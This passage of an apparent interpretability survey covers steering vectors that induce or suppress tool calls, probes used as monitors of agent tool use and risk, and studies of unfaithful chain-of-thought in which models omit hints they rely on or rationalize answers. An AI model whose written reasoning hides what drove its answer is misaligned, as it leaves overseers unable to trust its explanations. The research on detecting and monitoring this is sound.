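The same vector worked on requests to search the web, query a database and send an email, which used different tools and verbs. In each domain, it induced a call on all 100 prompts where the model otherwise made none and suppressed the call on all 100 where the model otherwise made one. The researchers kept the vector's direction but used separate examples to adjust its length for each domain. The prompts had the same layout as the coding prompts, and the two prompts in each pair again differed in one word.

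Gong and colleagues ran a harder test on telecom support conversations from τ²-Bench, a customer-service simulation. The conversations were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long and included 16 to 43 tools and a history of earlier calls. The researchers left the text unchanged and did not adjust the vector. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls Qwen3-8B would have made, and adding it induced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. With random vectors of the same length, these rates were 1.5% and 0.0%.

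The tests also included requests written with no action verb, such as statements that the user hasn't got to something yet. Subtracting the vector suppressed 93.1% of the 160 calls tested. At 1.5 times the strength, it suppressed all of them, compared with 16.2% for a random vector.

The researchers repeated the work in six other models, computing a new vector for each.

| Model | Calls suppressed in τ²-Bench | Calls induced in τ²-Bench | Calls suppressed without an action verb |
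|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 45.0% | 35.5% |

The direction does transfer, since it was found by changing one word in a coding request and still affects decisions in the middle of a telecom conversation. But perfect control on the simple pairs was a poor predictor of its effect there. Qwen3-8B still made nearly two thirds of the calls. This may be partly because the researchers had adjusted the vector's length in the three new domains but not here. The 7.5% for Qwen3.5-4B is harder to explain, because its vector came from τ²-Bench telecom conversations.

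The last column also needs some caution because calls in Qwen3.5-9B are easy to disrupt. A random vector at 1.5 times the strength suppressed 73.8% of the calls without an action verb.

### A default to call tools

The vector is a difference between two averages, so it cannot show whether "write" pushes the model towards a tool call or "discuss" pushes it away from one. To find out, Gong and colleagues used neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process" and removed parts of the prompt. The table gives the average probability that Qwen3-8B starts with a tool call.

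| Parts of the prompt besides the request | Neutral verb | Verb such as "discuss" |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool schema and format template | 85% | 0.4% |
| Without the tool schema | 95% | 41% |
| Without the format template | about 0% | about 0% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |

Researchers have concluded that the format template makes the model call a tool by default, and that requests for analysis suppress this default. Refusal seems to work similarly, with one direction overriding a strong tendency to comply.

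The model's internals partly support this account. MLPs in layers 20 to 23 produce most of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. When transcoders were used to split these MLPs into features, the features more active on "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much as those more active on "write" prompts. Removing the five features that most strongly suppress calls raised the share of calls on "discuss" prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while removing random features left it at 2.5%. Five of the 655,360 features therefore have a considerable effect, but about three quarters of the prompts still produced no call after their removal.

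The default also depends on the request. When the prompt contained only the programming problem, with no verb, the model called the tool just 32.3% of the time, so even a neutral verb makes a call more likely. Whether a verb suppresses calls also depends on the tool. "Review" led to a call in 4% of cases when the tool wrote files but in 100% when the tool submitted reviews. The model must combine the verb with the available tools, and Gong and colleagues have not worked out how it does so.

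Researchers can intervene on the decision through a compact vector, but the computation behind it is spread across much of the network. A search for the connections involved reached a faithfulness of only 0.28 with 10,000 connections and 0.81 with 100,000. The researchers traced how the vector forms using only pairs of requests with a changed verb, and they acknowledge that requests without that change may reach the same state by another route.

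All of these measurements cover only the first token, so they do not show which tool the model would choose, whether it would fill in the arguments correctly, or whether a call was wise. Gong and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the model responded without reasoning first.

### Which tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between tools in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. For each tool, they averaged the model's activations at the end of two or three example requests. Subtracting one tool's average from another's gives a direction for steering the model from the first tool to the second.

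With 15 invented tools, steering switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of cases across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Random vectors did so in at most three of 210 cases. Steering's success rate fell to between 31% and 43% on individual calls in stored customer-service conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. It also fell to between 20% and 25% when the list grew to 150 tools.

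Most of this steering took place in the last layer, where it may only raise the score of the tool's name. It could not turn a call to get_weather into a call to get_news, for instance, because both names start with the same token. To test whether the vector has any other effect, Wu and colleagues removed the part that raises the name's score directly. In the last layer, this left at most two successful switches out of 210. In the middle layers of the three models they examined, 92% to 100% of the switches still worked, so the vector there does more than directly raise the name's score.

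The right tool can be read from the activations, but this is less informative because a separate text encoder that saw only the user's request identified the tool about as well. The activations may reflect only the topic of the request, which is usually enough to guess the tool.

Tools also differ from most concepts that researchers steer because the model gets their descriptions from the prompt. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering vectors for tool use have an irregular geometry, and argues that this is expected because the model's weights do not contain the tools. This is some reason to doubt that every set of tools has directions as simple as the one Gong and colleagues found.

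### Models that reason before they act

In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, wrote out their thoughts before deciding whether to call a tool. A probe on their activations before the first word of reasoning predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 on two benchmarks. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

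This could mean that the models had already decided, but the probe may instead have detected the type of request. Some prompts in one benchmark offer no tools, for example, which makes the outcome easy to predict. Steering is better evidence that the models had already decided. At the highest strength, it flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of them.

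In one case, the user asked for a song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it could not play music. Under steering, it generated reasoning that justified setting the volume to 100, and then did so.

Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the vector from activations before the reasoning but applied it throughout, including while the model was writing. The experiment therefore shows that this direction influences the decision in reasoning models too, but not that the decision was final before the reasoning began.

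### Whether a call is needed

Models often call tools they do not need. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six Qwen3 and Llama models on tasks ranging from easy sums to trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented facts. Each model first answered without tools, and a tool counted as necessary if the model failed. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

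A probe on the activations before the response predicted whether a tool was necessary, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that models encode whether they need a tool but fail to act on that information. The probe may partly be detecting the task's difficulty from its wording, such as the size of the numbers. It did almost as well within each difficulty level, but those levels still mix 15 kinds of task.

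The researchers also used the probe to reduce tool calls. When it predicted that no tool was necessary, they started the model's response with a sentence saying that it could solve the problem directly. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. The best prompt with similar accuracy cut tool calls by only 4.2%. Asking the model to reason first about whether it needed a tool worked worse for the Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described a tool call but never made a valid one.

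*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained one probe to predict whether a tool is necessary and another to predict whether the model is about to call one. The second probe could predict the model's action from most layers.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried to make such a monitor easier to inspect. They trained probes on sparse autoencoder features from GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using recorded multi-step agent sessions. The probes that predicted whether the next step required a tool were 75.3% accurate for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Ordinary probes on the residual stream were more accurate, at 81.8% and 81.0%.

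In replayed sessions, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the feature-based probe flagged about three quarters of these failures. The probe also wrongly flagged 23% of the steps in the test data that needed no tool. It was not trained on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark where its predictions matched the correct decision in 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. Gemma called a tool in 98.5% of the BFCL steps that needed none.

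A second probe rated the risk of the next tool call as low, medium or high, and was right 90.3% of the time for GPT-OSS. Since 89% of the calls were low-risk, a monitor that always answered "low" would have been nearly as accurate, but it would have missed all 69 high-risk calls. The probe caught 49 of them.

Tatsat and Shater argue that the loss of accuracy is worth it because an auditor can see which features triggered a warning. But the features that most strongly indicate the need for a tool have labels such as "numerical values, sequences" and "legal and formal language", which describe the text more than a decision. They also removed features to see which ones mattered, but measured the effect on the probe, using 10 steps per model. This explains the monitor's warnings but does not establish what causes the model to call a tool.

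### Detecting a wrong call

A monitor could also catch calls with the wrong tool or the wrong arguments. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on last-layer activations from the call. The tasks were mostly calculations about subjects such as loans and health. A call counted as wrong if its tool name or arguments differed from the reference call.

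| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "correct" | Wrong calls caught | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 57% | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 83% | 62% | 34% |

For Qwen-7B, the classifier was less accurate than assuming that every call is correct, and two out of three warnings were false. A simpler method, resampling, runs the model several times and checks whether the calls agree. It reached 94% to 95% accuracy with hardly any false warnings, and it caught 79% of the wrong calls for GPT-OSS, 73% for Llama and 45% for Qwen. Healy and colleagues say that their classifier catches more, but the figures they compare average over correct and wrong calls. When only wrong calls are counted, the classifier beats resampling for Qwen but not for GPT-OSS or Llama. The classifier's advantage is speed, since it needs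 no extra runs.

Wu and colleagues also used their tool vectors to predict when a model would choose the wrong tool. If a request is about equally close to two tools, the model may be more likely to choose the wrong one. On BFCL, this signal had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 in three models, which made only 10 to 19 errors each.

Most of that success came from an incidental pattern in the data. Nearly all the errors occurred with lists in which at least two tools had example requests, and predicting errors from this fact alone gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the signal scored 0.51 to 0.63, not much better than guessing. The probability the model assigns to each tool's full name did better overall, at 0.84 to 0.89, but takes longer to compute.

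Wu and colleagues also replaced the most doubtful calls with the tool that the activations pointed to, and accuracy fell in every model. An internal signal can thus be related to errors without being a better guide to the right tool than the model's own output.

### Correction and repair

Changing a wrong decision does not necessarily make it right. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, distinguish four things a model can do with a request: call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly, or decline. They illustrate the problem with a model that steering moves from searching for flights to asking the user a question:

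- If the user left out the departure city, asking is right, and steering has repaired the decision.
- If no available tool can handle the request, the model should decline. It has exchanged one error for another.
- If the user gave all the details, the search was right and steering has broken it.

By the measure that Gong and colleagues use, all three would count equally as suppressed calls.

Li and Li trained a probe to recognise particular kinds of error and steered the model only when the probe detected one. On 548 test requests, this gave Phi-3.5-mini a net gain of 55 correct decisions, compared with 14 for a random vector. The probe fired on 200 wrong decisions of the kinds it was meant to find. Steering corrected 107 of them, changed 46 to a different wrong action, and left 47 unchanged. The probe also fired on 93 correct decisions, and steering made 52 of those wrong. Making the probe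 stricter did not solve this, because even at a high threshold, steering made more than half of the correct decisions it flagged wrong.

In two of the seven models, the vectors were no better than chance. On Mistral-7B, the intended vector gained 12 decisions, while random vectors gained 29 on average. A study that didn't test random vectors could have reported the gain of 12 as a success.

For three models, Li and Li fixed their criteria before looking at the test data. One criterion was that, of the wrong decisions that steering changed, clearly more than half should become correct. The rates for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B were 58% and 63%, but with so few cases the true rates could have been below half. Only Qwen3-8B met all the criteria. Steering changed 38 of its 87 errors to the right action and 14 to another wrong one, so 73% of the changed errors were corrected (95% confidence interval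 60% to 85%). No correct decision became wrong, but the probe had fired on only six of them, too few to show that steering is safe when it is applied to correct decisions.

Li and Li got nearly the same improvement in Qwen3-8B without changing its activations, by shifting the scores of the possible actions at the output. This corrected 37 errors, compared with 38 for the repair that changed activations. It changed 21 to another wrong action, compared with 14, but that difference was not statistically significant.

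## Long written reasoning

Gong and colleagues could treat a tool call as a one-token decision because they had switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. With that mode on, the model would have written a chain of thought first. Researchers could just read the chain of thought if it reliably described how the model reached its answer. Otherwise, they have to explain the computation behind it, and they developed most of their methods for explaining a single token.

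### Whether the text explains the answer

Turpin and colleagues (2023) raised early doubts by showing that the wording of a prompt can bias a model's answer without the model mentioning this in its explanation, as Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests models without a biasing prompt, by cutting off their reasoning after each sentence to see what they would answer at that point. If the answer stays the same from the third sentence on, the model had probably reached its conclusion before it wrote the rest.

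This tests whether the model needs the text, not whether the text is accurate. A justification that a model writes after reaching its answer can still give the real reasons. A model can also benefit from the extra forward passes it runs while writing, even if the text explains nothing. Pan and colleagues, for example, describe models that solved complex reasoning tasks by writing only dots.

Reasoning models still leave out hints they rely on. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that these models often mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026). Researchers disagree about what an omission proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to check option C first. If the check is sound, the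 chain of thought may correctly show why the model chose C, even though it omits why the model checked C first.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, with no hint. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be Yes, and had 15 models answer each question ten times with written reasoning. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

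1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. On questions of that type, the model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5%.
3. The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was further south, it answered No, saying that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered No when asked whether the salt flat was further south, this time saying that the comparison makes little sense between continents. Its written reasoning didn't mention a preference for No in either case.

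GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04% (two pairs) with it. The rate for DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, was 0.37%.

The low rates do not show that these models' reasoning is faithful. A model that answers every question correctly would score zero however it reached its answers, and Arcuschin and colleagues describe consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The high rates may not reflect unfaithful reasoning either, because reversing a question may change which facts a model recalls. In a typical model, though, 18% of the unfaithful pairs showed a change of argument without such a change in the facts. The rates also depend on how carefully the questions are worded. They ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% in earlier versions of the study and fell after Arcuschin and colleagues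 removed ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, which is more than the entire unfaithfulness rate of the best models.

Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Some answers contained a step that didn't justify its conclusion. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers, wrote that it had carefully examined the constraints, and concluded that no solution existed for any larger exponent. Reasoning models did this less often than ordinary models from the same three developers. In separate chats, the strongest models recognised such steps as illogical, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were aware of the errors. But a model can recognise a flaw when asked about it without having noticed it while writing, in which case the text would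 faithfully record the model's flawed reasoning.

### When a model depends on its steps

A model may need its written steps for one task and not for another. Jia and Mu reported a test of this in September 2026. They took a model's correct answers that had at least three steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, openly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

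The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The table shows how often each model followed the error, with its normal accuracy on the same questions in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
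| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Each model followed errors more often on the tasks it did worse on. This was also true of the DeepSeek model, a reasoning model, although Jia and Mu describe it as an exception because it did better on MMLU than on GSM8K. The DeepSeek model followed far fewer errors overall, possibly because it learned to check its work during training.

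The comparison between task sets is flawed because Jia and Mu changed numbers and operations on GSM8K but inserted false statements in words on the other two. They therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma. False statements misled it on only 6.5% of GSM8K runs, while wrong numbers misled it on 64.5% of runs on a harder arithmetic task. Their statistical model attributes 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. That understates how much the kind of error can matter, since false statements misled Gemma on 18.6% of runs on the same harder arithmetic task.

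The best-controlled evidence comes from within MMLU, where all questions have the same format. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. Two human annotators checked a random sample and judged that Gemma had followed the error in none of the GSM8K runs, 15% of the MMLU runs and 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard runs. Their judgments support the overall order of the three benchmarks but suggest a smaller gap, since the automatic labels had put the BIG-Bench Hard figure at 44%.

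A conclusion about written reasoning drawn from easy tasks may therefore be wrong for hard ones. Someone who tested Gemma only on school word problems would conclude that its written steps hardly affect its answers, and an explanation of those answers could leave the steps out and lose little. On hard arithmetic, the same model continues from the numbers in its written steps, so an explanation without them would omit part of the computation. This fits the proofs that writing out steps lets a transformer solve problems it cannot solve in one pass.

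"Hard" here means hard for the model being tested. Jia and Mu tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters, and a problem at the limit of Gemma's ability may be trivial for a current commercial model. Researchers who give a large model problems that suited a small one could easily end up studying written reasoning that the large model does not need.

The test also measures only whether the written reasoning affects the answer. A model that follows a wrong number is evidently using the text, but this does not show that its original steps described its internal computation. A model that ignores an error may have detected it and returned to the question, which is still in its context, without writing that it did so.

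### Ten predictions in a row

Researchers can apply single-token methods to a longer text by treating each step as a separate task. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) does this with Llama-2 7B and questions about invented categories, about which the model could not have learned any facts in training. A typical question is whether Max is bright, given that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus.

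Six worked examples in the prompt made the model answer in five short sentences with a fixed form. It first repeated that Max is a lempus and that lempuses are tumpuses, and inferred that Max is a tumpus. It then repeated the rule about brightness and applied it to Max. Dutta and colleagues divided this answer into ten predictions, two per sentence. The model selected the next sentence's topic in five of them, copied a stated fact in three, such as that lempuses are tumpuses, and inferred something new in two, such as that Max is a tumpus.

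The researchers expected to find a separate circuit for each kind of prediction, but the important attention heads overlapped heavily. The heads they had selected for inference also worked for deciding and copying. Depending on the step, they could replace the output of 475 to 663 of the model's 1,024 heads with averages and keep 88% to 100% of its correct predictions. The remaining several hundred heads are a much less compact explanation than the 26 heads identified for the apple prompt in GPT-2 small.

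Several heads, all in the second half of Llama-2, wrote the answer to each step at the same time. Dutta and colleagues traced the sources of these answers. Some heads drew on the question and others on the sentences the model had already written, especially at the two inference steps. Others took the correct token from the worked examples, where it had a different role, so they produced it for the wrong reason. Llama-2 therefore appears to use its own text, along with other sources, to reach the same answer.

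The evidence for these routes is weaker than the evidence that the heads matter. Dutta and colleagues followed attention patterns and decoded what each head wrote, but they did not block one route to see whether the model then relied on another. They also left out the MLPs and acknowledge that free-form reasoning may involve mechanisms their template does not capture. Nguyen and colleagues later used stronger causal tests and found small sets of heads behind the decisions in deductive traces, but those traces also consisted of short, regular steps.

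### Sentences as units

Reasoning models write long text that does not follow a predictable series of steps. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) propose explaining this text sentence by sentence. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, keeping one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

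To measure how much a sentence matters, they compared two sets of 100 continuations, or rollouts. In one set, the model continues after the sentence. In the other, it starts just before the sentence and usually writes something else there. Bogdan and colleagues discarded rollouts in which the new sentence meant much the same as the old one, then compared the final answers:

importance = D_KL( p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence) )

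D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 if they are identical. Suppose 80% of rollouts with the original sentence end in the answer 19 and 20% in 20. If a different sentence changes the shares to 30% and 70%, the importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those in which the model went back on an earlier step, mattered most. Sentences that recalled facts or did calculations mattered less. But when Bogdan and colleagues used an older method, interrupting the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer, calculations had the largest effect. The two results are compatible because a calculation can supply the answer even though an earlier plan had made that calculation almost inevitable.

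One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. The share of correct rollouts falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 would miss this rise, because the model has not yet done the conversion and still gets the answer wrong.

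This takes a great deal of computing. An average solution has 144 sentences, so at 100 rollouts per sentence it needs about 14,400 rollouts. If each rollout is half as long as the solution, the model has to generate roughly 30 million tokens to explain a solution of 4,208 tokens, or 600 million for all 20 solutions. The actual total may be lower, since Bogdan and colleagues analysed only the sentences before the model had settled on an answer.

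Bogdan and colleagues also looked for "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attend mostly to sentences containing plans, doubts or checks of earlier work. To test whether the heads matter, they ablated them while the model solved 32 problems, on which it normally scored 64.1%. Ablating 128 heads made no significant difference. Ablating 512 of the model's 1,920 heads reduced accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 37.3% when they ablated other heads from the same layers. Receiver heads thus contribute somewhat more than average, but the difference became clear only after they had ablated over a quarter of the model's heads.

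A third method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the predictions in every later sentence change. It takes much less compute, with only one extra pass over the text for each blocked sentence, and it shows which sentences depend directly on which others. In the binary problem, it linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 to the later discovery of a discrepancy, and then to the explanation that leading zeros don't count. Blocking attention puts the model in an unusual state, so Bogdan and colleagues checked the results against the rollouts. The two sets of results were positively correlated in 19 of 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

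The rollouts provide good causal evidence about the text, and they gave a similar ranking of sentence types in a Llama-based reasoning model on the same ten problems. They do not explain what happened inside the model when it wrote sentence 13 instead of stopping at 20. The choice of problems may also have favoured the method. One sentence can more easily change the outcome when a model solves a problem about half the time than when it nearly always succeeds, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that few sentences would matter on easy problems.

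### Features that respond to "wait"

Sparse autoencoders might provide the missing internal explanation if they contained features for reasoning itself. Researchers usually look for such features by comparing activations on written reasoning with activations on other text. But reasoning traces are full of words such as "wait" and "let", and a feature that only detects one of these words would also stand out in this comparison.

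The sparsity penalty gives a mathematical reason to expect this, because it tends to make an autoencoder drop small contributions. Suppose "wait" adds a contribution of 1 along a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning has the same total length but is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. If the penalty removes everything below 0.2, the autoencoder keeps the cue word's contribution and loses nearly all of the rest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this, though for an idealised autoencoder.

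Experiments published in January 2026 tested the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, the researchers inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate it into ordinary text. A feature for reasoning should hardly respond, since adding "wait" to a news report does not turn it into reasoning. Yet between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active than on the same kind of text without the words.

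That range includes features with only small effects, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the strongest effect among several ways of inserting the words. In the seven main combinations of model and layer, each tested on two datasets, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect. The results were similar when the researchers selected features by two other measures.

Features that did not respond to inserted words went through a harder test. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro described the pattern the feature might detect, then wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased real reasoning to try to keep the meaning without activating the feature. After up to ten rounds, Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

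The test was strict, requiring a feature to respond to reasoning in any wording and stay inactive on everything else, while a capable model searched for exceptions. Many features with less ambitious labels might fail it too. The result is convincing evidence against labelling a feature "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning text, but Ma and colleagues do not conclude that the models lack internal representations of reasoning. They note that these could be spread over many features, take a nonlinear form, or share a feature with a cue word.

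A feature for "wait" could also affect reasoning by making the model write the word. Bogdan and colleagues found that expressions of doubt, which often begin with "wait", were among the most important sentences. Ma and colleagues strengthened the top three features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell or stayed the same. The features therefore influence the output, but strengthening them did not improve the model's reasoning. The steering test was small, and Ma and colleagues regard steering as an unreliable sign of what a feature represents.

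### What hidden states add to the text

A model's activations may contain information that its text omits, such as the influence of a hint. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and excluded responses whose text mentioned the hint. They then trained probes to recognise motivated responses.

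Before the model wrote anything, the probes could predict whether it would switch its answer, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. After it finished writing, the probes could distinguish answers that had changed because of the hint from answers that would have been the same without it, and they did so better than GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the full text. However, the researchers trained the probes on thousands of labelled examples of this task, while GPT-5-nano worked from instructions.

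In one middle layer of Qwen-3-8B, a probe could identify the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle of the text, then rose to 95% near the end. Probes could also recover the hinted option at the end when the model had not chosen it, so the late rise does not show that the hint influenced the answer. All these results are predictive, and Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on cause motivated reasoning.

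Jia and Mu's probes predicted with 86% accuracy whether Gemma would follow an inserted error, but steering the model's activations gave little control over whether it did. Adding the corresponding direction to the activations did not change the model's behavior. Steering along eight directions at once stopped it from following the error in 14 of 57 cases at the strongest setting.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve GSM8K problems with written steps and stored the residual stream at each token. They then asked for the answer alone, copied one stored state into the end of that prompt, and let the model continue. Without a copied state, Llama got only 8.7% of the direct answers right, compared with 84.6% when it wrote out its steps. With a copied state, at least one choice of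 token and layer produced the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 that Llama had got wrong when it wrote out its steps.

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the hidden states can contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written reasoning fails. The 99.5% is an upper limit, like the success rate of back-patching on two-step questions. They tried every token in every second layer, or about 3,200 attempts for a 200-token solution in Llama. Typical attempts succeeded 18% to 33% of the time, depending on the layer. The content of the copied states mattered, because only 20.7% of the successful attempts still worked when the researchers replaced the states with random vectors of the same length.

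The role of the copied state is less clear, but the results suggest that many copied states made the model start reasoning again, with the question still in its context. When Llama gave only an answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, little better than without a copied state, although a state containing the solution should have let it answer at once. When it wrote out full steps despite the instruction not to, it was right 62.5% of the time. States from early in the reasoning worked better than later ones, and states at verbs worked better than those at the results of calculations. A few thousand new attempts at a problem the model had previously got wrong would probably include a correct one.

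The intervention is causal, so it shows that a single state can change how the model responds and whether it succeeds. But to show that a failed chain of thought contained the missing solution, researchers would need to copy its states into a prompt without the question, or into one with different numbers, and check whether the answer to the original problem still appears.

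## Practical use compared with simpler methods

An intervention on a model's internals can work and still be of no use to an engineer if resampling, a better prompt or some extra training would achieve the same result. Asking a model the same question again, for example, is much easier than copying an activation into it.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a standard for practical use. They call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide an action towards some goal outside interpretability, such as accuracy or safety. The action has to be one that people would not have taken without the insight. Work can meet this standard to different degrees on two dimensions:

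- Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action. A remark that a finding could inform safety research is at the low end, and an exact procedure is at the high end.
- Validation is how well they have tested that the action helps.

The circuit for the indirect-object task ranks low on both, since the researchers who found its 26 attention heads recommended no changes based on them. Orgad and colleagues still consider such exploratory work essential because later methods build on it.

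Some researchers blame three kinds of barrier for the lack of practical results. The first is incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without showing any use for it, while reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. The second is methodological. Many studies use small models and single-token answers, compare their method only with other interpretability methods, or propose no action. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough. The third is that the methods are hard to use without specialist knowledge, and most require access to a model's weights, which the companies with the strongest models rarely give.

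One proposed remedy for weak comparisons is to test each interpretability method against prompting and fine-tuning, using ordinary measures such as accuracy. For example, a steering vector for refusal should make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably than a well-written prompt does, without making it worse at anything else.

### Sparse autoencoders against prompts and plain vectors

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large comparison of this kind on two instruction-trained models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The methods had to detect each concept in a text and to make the model write about that concept.

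For detection, another language model wrote the texts that contained the concept, while the texts without it were ordinary responses from the Gemma model itself. The test set also included difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then gave the result 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

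score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A fluent response that follows the instruction but only partly includes the concept gets 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. If the concept is missing, the score is 0. A method can't win just by filling the text with the concept, because the score also depends on fluency and following the instruction.

Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. For detecting concepts, one of the best methods was also one of the simplest, a direction computed as the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept. Sparse autoencoders did worse than this direction at both steering and detection, even though the concepts came from the published labels of the autoencoders' features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to match it.

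The labels, which language models had written automatically, may have been part of the problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took labels from human data instead, using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they looked for a tag that was present when the feature was often active and absent otherwise. They kept the 50 best matches among features that also seemed able to influence the output, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature.

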